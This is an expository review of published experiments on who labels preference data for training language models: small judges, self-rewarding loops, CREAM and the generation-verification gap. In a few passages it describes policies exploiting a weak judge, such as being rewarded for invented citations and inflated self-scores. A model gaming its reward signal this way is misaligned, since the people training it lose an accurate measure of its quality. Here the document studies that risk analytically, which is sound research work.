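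Other results in the paper suggest a similar amount of noise. GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, two more judges of about the same size as OPT-125M, led to gold rewards of 4.55 and 4.87 with the same policy. The gold rewards from these three similarly sized judges thus differed almost as much as those from the four judges that ranged from 125 million parameters to GPT-4.

Tao and Li also varied how much of the data went to training the judge. When they used only a sixteenth of it, the policy trained on the judge's labels scored 4.31, close to the 4.37 of the policy trained on human labels. A few thousand human labels may therefore be enough to train the judge. But the policy trained on human labels scored lower here, with about 94,000 pairs, than it had with 50,000. More human labels should not make a policy worse, so the most likely explanation is again noise of a few tenths of a point.

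The experiment rules out a large effect of judge size on this dataset, but it could easily miss an effect of 0.3. For comparison, moving from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the 2.7-billion-parameter one added 0.75.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Training on the small judge's labels raised the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's gold reward by 2.61. Tao and Li measured this gain from the original OPT model, which had not been fine-tuned and so had not been trained to hold a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on almost any set of reasonable chat answers would have helped it. Comparing the result with a policy that stops after supervised fine-tuning would show how much of the gain came from that step alone.

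When Tao and Li skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran DPO directly on the original model, the gain fell from 2.61 to 1.61. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning accounts for roughly 1.0 of the gain.

The other estimate comes from the appendix on random noise. Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, then trained one policy on all the pairs, one on only the unflipped pairs and one on only the flipped pairs. The policy trained on unflipped pairs scored 4.57, while the one trained on flipped pairs scored 1.53, which is 0.69 below the original model. If unflipped and flipped labels have about equal and opposite effects on the score, a policy that got no information from the labels would score midway between these two, at about 3.05, which is 0.8 above the original model.

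The two estimates are crude but agree fairly well. Supervised fine-tuning probably accounted for about a third of the gain, and the labels for most of the rest. So the experiment shows that a policy can learn something from a tiny judge's labels, though less than one might infer from the figure of 2.61.

Tao and Li trained a policy only on the pairs where the small judge contradicted the human annotator, so every label was wrong by the human standard. The policy's gold reward still rose by 1.79. Supervised fine-tuning can account for about half of that rise, but not the rest. It also can't account for the 2.5-point gap between this policy and the one trained on randomly chosen reversed labels, which were also all wrong.

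### Human labels as a weak standard

Tao and Li reply that the human labels are noisy too. When the small judge contradicted the human label, the gold reward model scored the judge's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 46%.

These figures are slightly below one half, so the humans were still slightly better labellers by both standards. The judge and the humans agreed on 60.6% of pairs, where their labels were equally accurate. On the other 39.4%, the gold model's preference matched the human label 11.4 percentage points more often than the judge's. Over the whole dataset, this gave the humans an advantage of only about 4.5 percentage points in accuracy as measured by the gold model. The judge was therefore almost as accurate as the humans, although scoring it against their labels would make it seem wrong on about two pairs in five.

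The judge's labels also preserved most of the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers, even though they contradicted the human labels on 39% of pairs. On average, the answers that humans preferred scored 1.52 higher in gold reward than the ones they rejected. With the judge's labels, the gap was 1.23, or 81% as large. Flipping 39% of the human labels at random would have left only 21% of the gap.

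These averages alone don't prove Tao and Li's claim that the judge errs mainly on close pairs. Large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, and some disputed pairs are far apart, such as the pair for the vegetable question, where the gap was 3.57. Tao and Li got better evidence by asking GPT-4 to judge each of 100 disputed pairs ten times. Its majority choice got 66% of the votes on average, compared with 84% on pairs where the judge and the human agreed. Ten coin flips give an average majority of about 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

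None of this fully explains the gain of 1.79. On the contradicted pairs, the judge's choices scored 0.36 lower than the answers it rejected, so training on them should have done slight harm. A plausible explanation is that the policy learns the judge's general rule instead of the individual labels. For example, the judge might tend to prefer answers that give information over answers that ask a question. That rule would have worked badly on the pairs where the judge contradicts humans, but the policy may still learn it from those pairs and write more informative answers to other prompts, where the rule works well. Random flips follow no rule that the policy could learn. Tao and Li did not test this explanation. It would also account for how a judge trained on human labels could produce better labels than the humans did, since the judge would learn what the annotators had in common and drop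 much of their individual noise.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. If human labels are this noisy, a judge that agrees with them 60.6% of the time has almost no room to improve, and HH-RLHF is a poor dataset for finding differences between judges. Afzali and colleagues, whose confidence weights rely on judges of this kind, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. Average agreement with humans rose only from 62.5% at half a billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion. Agreement rose by 15 points from the smallest to the largest of the prompted PaLM 2 judges, which labelled summaries.

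Galatolo and Beloucif also prompted models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to label three datasets. As model size increased, agreement with the existing labels rose from 50% to 90% on Nectar and from 50% to 71% on UltraFeedback, but on HH-RLHF it stayed between 47% and 51%. Whether larger judges appear better therefore depends on the dataset. Larger models may do better on Nectar and UltraFeedback partly because they resemble GPT-4, which labeled both datasets. On HH-RLHF, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity got 57% to 62% of the same labels right, so the prompted models' lower scores may reflect trouble with the task as well as noisy labels.

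Burns and colleagues had earlier found a clear loss when a small model's labels replaced human ones. Tao and Li point out that the earlier work measured accuracy on human test labels, while they measured the quality of the answers a policy writes. Their objection is reasonable for a dataset as noisy as HH-RLHF, but their measure replaces human annotators' judgments with scores from a gold reward model.

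### Five strong judges

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar comparison with much stronger judges. Five prompted models labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with their answers, and the developers ran DPO on each set of labels. The trained policies' average scores on a set of benchmarks were:

| Judge | Average score | AlpacaEval |
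|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The 0.7-point range between judges may be almost half of the total gain from preference training, although the developers describe the judges as performing similarly. In other runs on UltraFeedback, preference training with the best settings raised an early version of the model's average score by 1.6 points, from 55.7 to 57.3. The two figures are comparable only if the judge comparison started from a similar model.

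Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or coding, which a change of preference labels can hardly affect. AlpacaEval, where a model compares chat answers, should be more sensitive. The policy trained on the 70-billion-parameter judge's labels scored two to three points below the others on it. It is hard to know how much of this gap is chance, because *Tulu 3* doesn't report how much DPO results vary between random seeds. Repeating supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model with five seeds moved its average by 0.3.

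The comparison also provides little evidence about small judges. The developers ran most of their data experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, and none of the five judges is known to be smaller than that, though OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini. The comparison mainly suggests that a developer who already has a good 70-billion-parameter judge gains only a little from a better one.

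The more recent *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) found a similar result with strong judges, although it trained on new answers over several rounds. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with either GPT-4o or Mistral Large as the judge. Replacing GPT-4o with Mistral Large as the judge preserved 82% of the gain in length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o, and all of the gain against an older version of GPT-4.

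### Labels without a judge

If a good judge adds so little, some datasets may not need one at all. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and generated one answer to each with Qwen 2.5 3B and another with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Instead of having a judge compare the answers, they always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

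The policy was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before its preference training. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, about the same as Qwen 2.5 3B at 57.5. After DPO on the unjudged pairs, it averaged 63.4. The official Tülu 3 model, which was trained with answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, averaged 63.0.

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the rule's labels. Changing about a fifth of the labels to those of a much stronger judge had almost no effect on the average, although the two policies differed on AlpacaEval.

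This doesn't mean that labels are irrelevant. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2. These are small changes, but a simpler test with bold section headings gave a much clearer result. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer at the start. The results after DPO depended entirely on the direction of the labels:

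| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the answers with three headings lowered the number of headings to 4.4, because it taught the model to imitate those answers. DPO taught the model that more headings were better, and it used far more headings than any answer in the data.

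The paper explains this with a simple model of classification. A student, a better teacher and a worse teacher each have a vector of parameters, and $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between these vectors and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's, which moves it along the difference $v$ between the two teachers' directions. It improves if

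$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $u_0$ is the part of the student's direction that is wrong (at right angles to the correct vector), and $u_v$ is the corresponding part of $v$. The first term is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers and not on how good either is, so two poor teachers can improve a better student. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the signal is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. For a student at 0.95 it is about 0.02, so a better student learns less from the same pair.

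The second term measures whether the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's existing errors. If it does, training makes those errors worse. Geng and colleagues prove that with many parameters this overlap is almost always tiny, provided the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. The proof doesn't cover related errors, which real language models may have because they learn from much the same text, and often from each other's answers.

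They also tested how large the gap has to be. They made 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The policy's average score improved as the gap between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55, and then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered much less once they were about as good as the policy's own. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, possibly because DPO was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were better than anything the policy could write.

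Delta learning suggests why judge size often makes little difference in these experiments. When one answer in each pair comes from a clearly better model, always choosing that model's answer gets about 80% of the labels right, so a better judge can improve only the rest. UltraFeedback also mixes answers from models of very different strength. A fairer test of a judge would use two answers from the same model, as developers usually do.

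### Original, cheap and random labels

Galatolo and Beloucif ran the most complete set of controls. They trained policies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on original, cheap or random labels for the same pairs, and compared the results with the policy before preference training. All the policies first had supervised fine-tuning on a separate instruction dataset, so that stage was the same for all three kinds of label.

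The automatic labels came from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes an answer. Galatolo and Beloucif trained the probe on 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. The probe has very few parameters, but its input comes from the policy itself, so it isn't a small judge in the same sense as OPT-125M.

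Another model compared how the policies trained on HH-RLHF with DPO answered 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained on the probe's labels won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Against original labels | Against random labels | Against no preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 32–66 | 48–43 | 71–19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24–67 | 36–33 | 40–30 |
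| Llama 3.2 3B | 34–61 | 39–33 | 42–30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26–63 | 38–32 | 40–26 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17–63 | 26–29 | 37–22 |

Training on the probe's labels clearly beat no preference training, which would normally count as success, but it barely beat training on random labels. With 500 prompts, its lead of three to seven points over random labels is only one or two standard errors. This suggests that much of the apparent gain came from something other than the information in the labels, such as a general change in style during DPO. Confirming this would require comparing random labels directly with no preference training, because two models that nearly tie with each other can still have different win rates against a third.

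The original labels beat the probe's by about two to one or more. Tao and Li used the same dataset and training method but found no advantage for human labels. Label agreement can't explain the difference, because the probe matched 57% to 62% of the human labels and OPT-125M matched 60.6%. OPT-125M learned from up to 50,000 human labels and the probe from 500, so OPT-125M may have made fewer errors on pairs with a large gap in quality. The two experiments also used different policies, supervised fine-tuning and judges of the final answers. Whatever the cause, two sets of labels that agree about equally often with human labels can have very different effects on the policy.

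Galatolo and Beloucif also estimated how many human labels would be as useful as the probe's labels. They compared DPO on the probe's 50,000 labels with DPO on smaller sets of original ones. Training on the probe's labels gave better results than training on 1,000 original labels for every policy except Gemma 3 4B, but worse results than training on 2,500 for all five. For the other four policies, the probe's 50,000 labels, which required only 500 human labels, were therefore about as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

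The reported results are much better with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between two answers instead of always pushing them further apart. On HH-RLHF, the 14-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO on the probe's labels beat the one trained on the original labels by 85% to 14%. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, random labels beat the probe's labels in all ten IPO runs, often by a huge margin. The most likely explanation is that IPO at these settings damaged the policy whenever the labels were consistent enough to learn from, while random labels mostly cancelled out and changed it little. Beating the original labels under those conditions is not good evidence that the probe's labels are accurate.

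Other experiments deliberately corrupt the original labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for policies trained with DPO on UltraFeedback after some of its labels were randomly flipped. Their win rate against a policy trained on the unflipped labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. A judge that made random errors would therefore do noticeable harm well before its labels became useless.

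*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on answer length, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on HH-RLHF. The trained policy ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly at the lowest flip rate. At the next rate, it ranked 62.3% correctly with random flips but only 51.7% with length-dependent ones, barely better than chance. This agrees with the theory that systematic errors are worse than random ones, although ranking accuracy doesn't directly measure the quality of the policy's answers. The result is also a reason for caution about small judges in general, because OPT-125M's errors happened to be fairly harmless on HH-RLHF, but a judge with the same label agreement and a strong preference for short or long answers might have done much more damage.

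### Mistakes the policy never finds

A fixed set of answers contains few that a judge badly overrates, and the policy cannot add more during training. Suppose a judge gives very high scores to answers with invented citations, and one answer in 10,000 contains one. A set of 50,000 pairs would have about ten such answers, so this flaw would make at most ten or so labels wrong, too few to detect by comparing trained policies. In online training, the same judge would reward the policy each time it invented a citation.

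A good result with fixed labels therefore shows that the judge is accurate enough on ordinary answers from existing models, but not how it would score answers from a policy that had trained against it for a long time. Even in offline training, the policy can learn to write answers unlike any in the dataset, as the jump from three headings to 81 shows. No judge scored those answers during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small judge's scores would have encouraged or stopped the habit.

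*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests what can happen when the judge labels new answers throughout DPO. The experiments trained policies with about 2 to 3 billion parameters to be harmless, using a much smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, as a deliberately weak judge. By that judge's scoring, the trained policies often beat their starting point on more than 90% of prompts. Some of them also lost more than 10% of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, a loss that could not be seen from their high win rates.

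The judge's size was probably not the only cause. When Oh and colleagues trained the Gemma policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge built for safety, the policy's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 12.4 when DeBERTa was the judge. Both averages varied widely between random seeds, because some runs collapsed and others hardly changed. They did not run the same judges on a fixed set of answers, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from labelling online.

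## Experiments in which the judge is no larger than the policy, or is the policy

In published experiments, policies have improved both when the judge was the same size as the policy and when the policy judged its own answers, though the gains from self-judging tend to run out after a few rounds. These policies improved even though a judge of the same size is unlikely to have much knowledge that the policy lacks, and self-judging adds no outside knowledge.

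### A same-size judge

In an early test, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 judges of three sizes label pairs of Reddit summaries. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% for the Large judge to 73.8% for the Small and 62.7% for the Extra-Small. They counted only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident, so agreement on the full dataset would probably be lower. They then trained two copies of an Extra-Small policy, one with the Large judge's labels and one with the Extra-Small judge's, each through an Extra-Small reward model.

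Human raters preferred the first policy to its starting point on 71% of summaries, and preferred the second to its starting point on 68%. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that the larger judge was better, but it is also weak evidence that the two judges were equally good. After adjustment for length, both win rates fell to 59%.

A drop of 15 points in label agreement therefore made the policy only slightly worse. Position bias probably explains part of this. On the 56% of pairs where the Extra-Small judge chose the same position in both orders, it almost always chose the second summary. Averaging the two results gave a label close to 50/50 if the judge was about equally sure both times. The reward model trained on these averages and would have learned almost nothing from such a pair, but label agreement counts a 51/49 label on the wrong side as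 a full error.

The accuracy of the reward models fits this explanation. The one trained on the Extra-Small judge's labels matched 66.4% of held-out human preferences, and the one trained on the Large judge's labels matched 74.2%. The gap in accuracy between these reward models, which were used to train the policies, was roughly half the gap between the judges, although the judges and reward models were tested on different pairs.

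In another of their experiments, a difference of about two points in agreement appeared to matter more than the earlier difference of fifteen. They trained two policies on labels from the Large judge, using a prompt that gave 76.1% agreement for one and a prompt that gave 78.0% for the other. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length.

Chance probably explains much of this. The second policy used the same judge and prompt as the policy in the main experiment, yet it beat the starting point 67% of the time in this evaluation and 71% in the other. That four-point difference is larger than the one between the Large and Extra-Small judges. The reward model behind the worse policy was also more accurate (77.9%) than the one behind the better policy (74.2%). Lee and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from two policies.

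### Scoring answers without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In direct scoring, a prompt asks the judge to rate one answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability $P(i \mid x, y)$ that the judge gives to each:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

An answer that gets equal probabilities for 7 and 8 scores 7.5. The training program rescales this number to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

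With the Extra-Small model as judge, direct scoring produced a policy that beat its starting point on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. Raters who saw the two policies' summaries side by side preferred direct scoring 60% of the time. Length accounts for some of this, but direct scoring still did better after adjusting for it, with 65% against 59% in the comparisons with the starting point and 56% side by side.

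Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. A reward model copies the judge imperfectly, and it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The judge can score any answer without further training. A policy may therefore learn better from a small judge's direct scores than from a reward model trained on that judge's labels.

On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters). The trained policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Training with the Large judge and a reward model had given a 63% win rate on this task, so using the starting policy as the judge did not measurably reduce performance.

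These results depend partly on how Lee and colleagues chose the final policies. They took four high-reward checkpoints from each training run, had another language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen answers themselves before picking a checkpoint. This would tend to exclude checkpoints where the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The experiment shows that training produced a better policy at some point, but it is not good evidence about how the policy would have behaved if training had continued.

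### The self-rewarding loop

In direct scoring, the judge stays the same while the policy changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the judge as well, using each newly trained model to judge its own answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
2. The same model scores each answer out of five, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
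3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt form a preference pair, unless they tie.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The trained model becomes the policy and judge for the next round.

This is offline labelling within each round, but the answers and the judge change every round, so it falls between labelling a fixed dataset and scoring answers throughout training.

The starting model was Llama 2 70B after supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues made the judging examples by having a model score answers that people had ranked, then keeping the judgments that matched the human ranking. They then ran two rounds of DPO. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, the length of the answers, and how often the judge ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

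| Model | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The policy and the judge both improved, so a loop may be possible in which a better judge trains a better policy, which is in turn a better judge. However, most of the judge's improvement came from judging examples provided by people, which raised its accuracy by 13.6 points from 65.1%. The two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points.

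Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints during DPO and decide when to stop each round. This is a much weaker signal than thousands of labels, but it could prevent a round from going badly wrong.

Answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to prefer longer ones. Human raters working blind also preferred the later models, but they were the paper's own authors, they covered only 50 prompts, and longer answers may have influenced them too. On tests with fixed right answers, the model's scores fell slightly over the two DPO rounds, from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues think the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected the gains to level off eventually.

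### Longer answers and higher scores

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested whether the gains remain when answers stop getting longer. The policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each one 11 times. The preferred answer was the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those scoring near the bottom. Average length then stayed at about 2,000 characters.

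The experiment compared a self-rewarding loop with a version called meta-rewarding, in which the model also trains on its own judgments. It compares two of its written judgments of the same answer and picks the better one, and DPO trains it to judge more like that. The length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.5% | 25.5% |
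| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The self-rewarding loop gained ten points with almost no increase in length, so longer answers cannot explain the whole benefit. But it gained only 0.6 points in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding was still improving. Even so, meta-rewarding finished only slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, by 29.1% to 27.3%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

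The judge was surprisingly poor given how well the loop worked. On ordinary pairs of answers from the original Llama model, it agreed with GPT-4 only 51.5% of the time before DPO and between 52.7% and 56.5% of the time during the self-rewarding rounds. With 170 pairs, the standard error is about four points, so most of these figures are hard to distinguish from chance.

The loop, however, trains on answers from near the top and bottom of a group of seven, which usually differ more in quality than ordinary pairs do. When the judge picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed 61.7% of the time before DPO, or 73.5% excluding ties. This is another case in which agreement on typical pairs underestimates a judge, because its errors on close pairs do little harm. Sampling more answers and training only on the extremes may also be an easy way to get more from a weak judge.

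Training the judge on its own verdicts inflated its scores and increased its position bias. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it picked the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. DPO then taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The last two rounds therefore trained only the policy's answers.

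A judge that gives almost every answer full marks cannot tell good answers from bad ones. In a loop like Yuan and colleagues', many pairs would tie and drop out of the data. In reinforcement learning, the scores would have almost no variance, and Razin and colleagues predict that this slows training. Here the judge still separated some answers by giving fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, even though it had been told to use whole numbers.

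*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also includes one comparison with a larger judge, Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model with about four times as many parameters as the policy. When Starling-RM-34B chose the pairs for the first round, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.6%, slightly below the starting point and about three points below the result with the policy's own judgments, probably because the larger judge favoured long answers. This shows that a larger judge can be a worse choice, although one round with one reward model can't show that self-judging is generally better.

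### When the loop makes the policy worse

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found much worse results with a different kind of self-judging. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers. Prompting these models to judge their own answers lowered accuracy in the first DPO round. They therefore scored answers by

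$$\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the model before any fine-tuning. Tao and Li's judge used the same kind of score. When a policy applies it to its own answers, the score can reinforce itself, since any habit that training has made more common will score highly in the next round, whether or not it is a good one.

The table gives average accuracy for this loop and for CREAM, the corrected version that Wang and colleagues propose. They ran the later rounds only with Llama 3.

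| DPO rounds | Llama 3, plain loop | Llama 3, CREAM | Llama 2, plain loop | Llama 2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | | |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | | |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | | |

The plain loop improved Llama 3 for one round and then did increasing harm, while it harmed Llama 2 from the start. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-scores with scores from an external reward model that could also use the correct answers, Llama 2 reached 59.4% after two rounds, so the problem was the labels rather than the repeated use of DPO.

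CREAM compares how the current model and the previous one rank the same five answers. Five answers form ten pairs, and if the two models order eight of them the same way, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. After averaging this rate over all prompts, training minimizes

$$C\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

This is label smoothing, and the disagreement between successive models sets the amount. If the judge always picked the same answer from a pair, ordinary DPO would keep pushing the two answers apart, whereas with $C = 0.8$ the best margin is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

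With Llama 3 in the plain loop, $C$ between the first two judges was only 0.39. Unrelated rankings would give 0.5, so on average the two judges' rankings were slightly opposed. Scores that change this much between rounds can't be a reliable measure of quality.

CREAM is meant to learn less from doubtful pairs, but it uses one average rate for the whole dataset, so it weakens good and bad labels equally. Much of the benefit may come simply from making DPO less aggressive. With Llama 2, a fixed rate chosen by trial and error gave 50.0% after two rounds, almost the same as CREAM's 50.5%. The automatic rate helped more with Llama 3, where CREAM reached 83.4% and the fixed rate 81.3%.

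Consistency also does not protect against a stable bias. If two successive models both prefer long answers, they will agree about them, and $C$ will be high. CREAM's consistency rate rose to 0.92 by the second comparison, but its judges still ranked no more than about 70% of answer pairs correctly. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) similarly uses agreement between different ways of getting a judgment from the same model. This could expose errors specific to one scoring method, but not a preference that all of them share.

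The Llama 3 loop with length control differs from this one in several ways, which makes it easier to reconcile the success of the first with the failure of the second. The successful loop began with human-derived examples of judging and averaged 11 written judgments per answer. Its success was measured by GPT-4's preferences in chat, whereas Wang and colleagues measured correct answers. A model can become better at chat, as judged by GPT-4, without getting more questions right, and Yuan and colleagues' benchmark scores show this too. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

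### Judging can be easier than answering

One reason a model can learn from itself is that recognizing a good answer may be easier than writing one. A person who can't solve a crossword clue may still see at once that a suggested word is right. If a policy can do the same, it can write several answers and train on the ones it judges to be good.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. For a policy $f$ and a judge $g$, it is

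$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of all the policy's answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the average quality after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's scores. Suppose the policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Then 71% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is about 11 points. If the judge accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, whatever that rate was, the gap would be zero.

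A policy that learns to imitate the accepted answers improves by about the size of the gap, minus whatever it fails to learn. Measuring the gap before training also avoids the common mistake of crediting the judge with gains that have another source. In Song and colleagues' experiments, accuracy sometimes rose by more than the gap after the first round, because fine-tuning had taught the policy to put its answer in the format the test required.

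They measured the gap on mathematics questions, sampling 128 answers to each from base models, which had only learned to predict text, in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The gap was zero or negative for the smallest models and Llama 2 7B with almost every judging method, but it was usually positive for larger models. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. A same-size judge is therefore more promising for a large policy than for a small one.

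They also paired different policies and judges from the same family. A larger judge gave a larger gap for the same policy, while a larger policy gave a smaller gap for the same judge, probably because a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot. Both trends are unfavorable for small judges, and Song and colleagues warn that a judge smaller than the policy may give no positive gap. This is more direct evidence about judge size than most training experiments provide, but it comes from prompted base models. Fine-tuning a small judge on human labels, as Tao and Li did, could give it skill that these models lacked.

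Judging isn't always easier than answering. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen 2 model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either. Self-judging is therefore a poor way to make a model more accurate about facts, even if it makes the answers clearer or better organized.

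On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only models with 70 billion or more parameters were notably more accurate on the answers they accepted than on all their answers. Qwen 2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles, and 25.8% of the answers it accepted were correct. Smaller models could not check answers reliably, even though a completed grid is much easier to check than to produce. The particular judge's ability to check a task matters more than whether the task is easier to check in principle.

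The gap also closes as the policy learns. Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds with Qwen 1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. By then the policy had learned to avoid the errors that the judge could detect.

Over the same rounds, the policy's answers became less varied. It became more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes rejected answers that were correct but rare, so the policy settled on a common wrong answer. Training longer on such labels could leave the policy unable to find some solutions it could find before.

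### Concentrating on answers the model already rates highly

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer a related explanation, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Self-training can't create information the model lacks, but a model may contain good answers it rarely writes. Training can make these answers more likely if the model also rates them highly.

The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to the complete answer. Finding the most probable answer is hard, because a language model chooses one word at a time. Suppose its first word is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it has three equally likely ways to finish, so each complete answer has probability 0.2. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, so that answer has probability 0.36. Always choosing the most likely next word leads to A and misses the most probable answer.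 But once the model has written out complete answers, comparing their probabilities is easy.

Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. On each set of questions, this beat picking the most probable word at each step for at least one model. They then fine-tuned models on the selected answers to get some of the same benefit from a single attempt. Phi 3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to the original model on difficult mathematics problems, but by only 2% on easier ones. These are favourable cases, because they chose combinations of models and tasks that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

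This rating has two weaknesses. A model that is poor at the task may give the highest probability to a wrong answer, and the method favours short answers because every extra word lowers the probability of the complete answer. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 choose from more samples, it did worse on grade-school mathematics because the selected answers left out useful working. Written self-judgments tend to make answers longer, so whether answers become shorter or longer depends on how the model scores itself.

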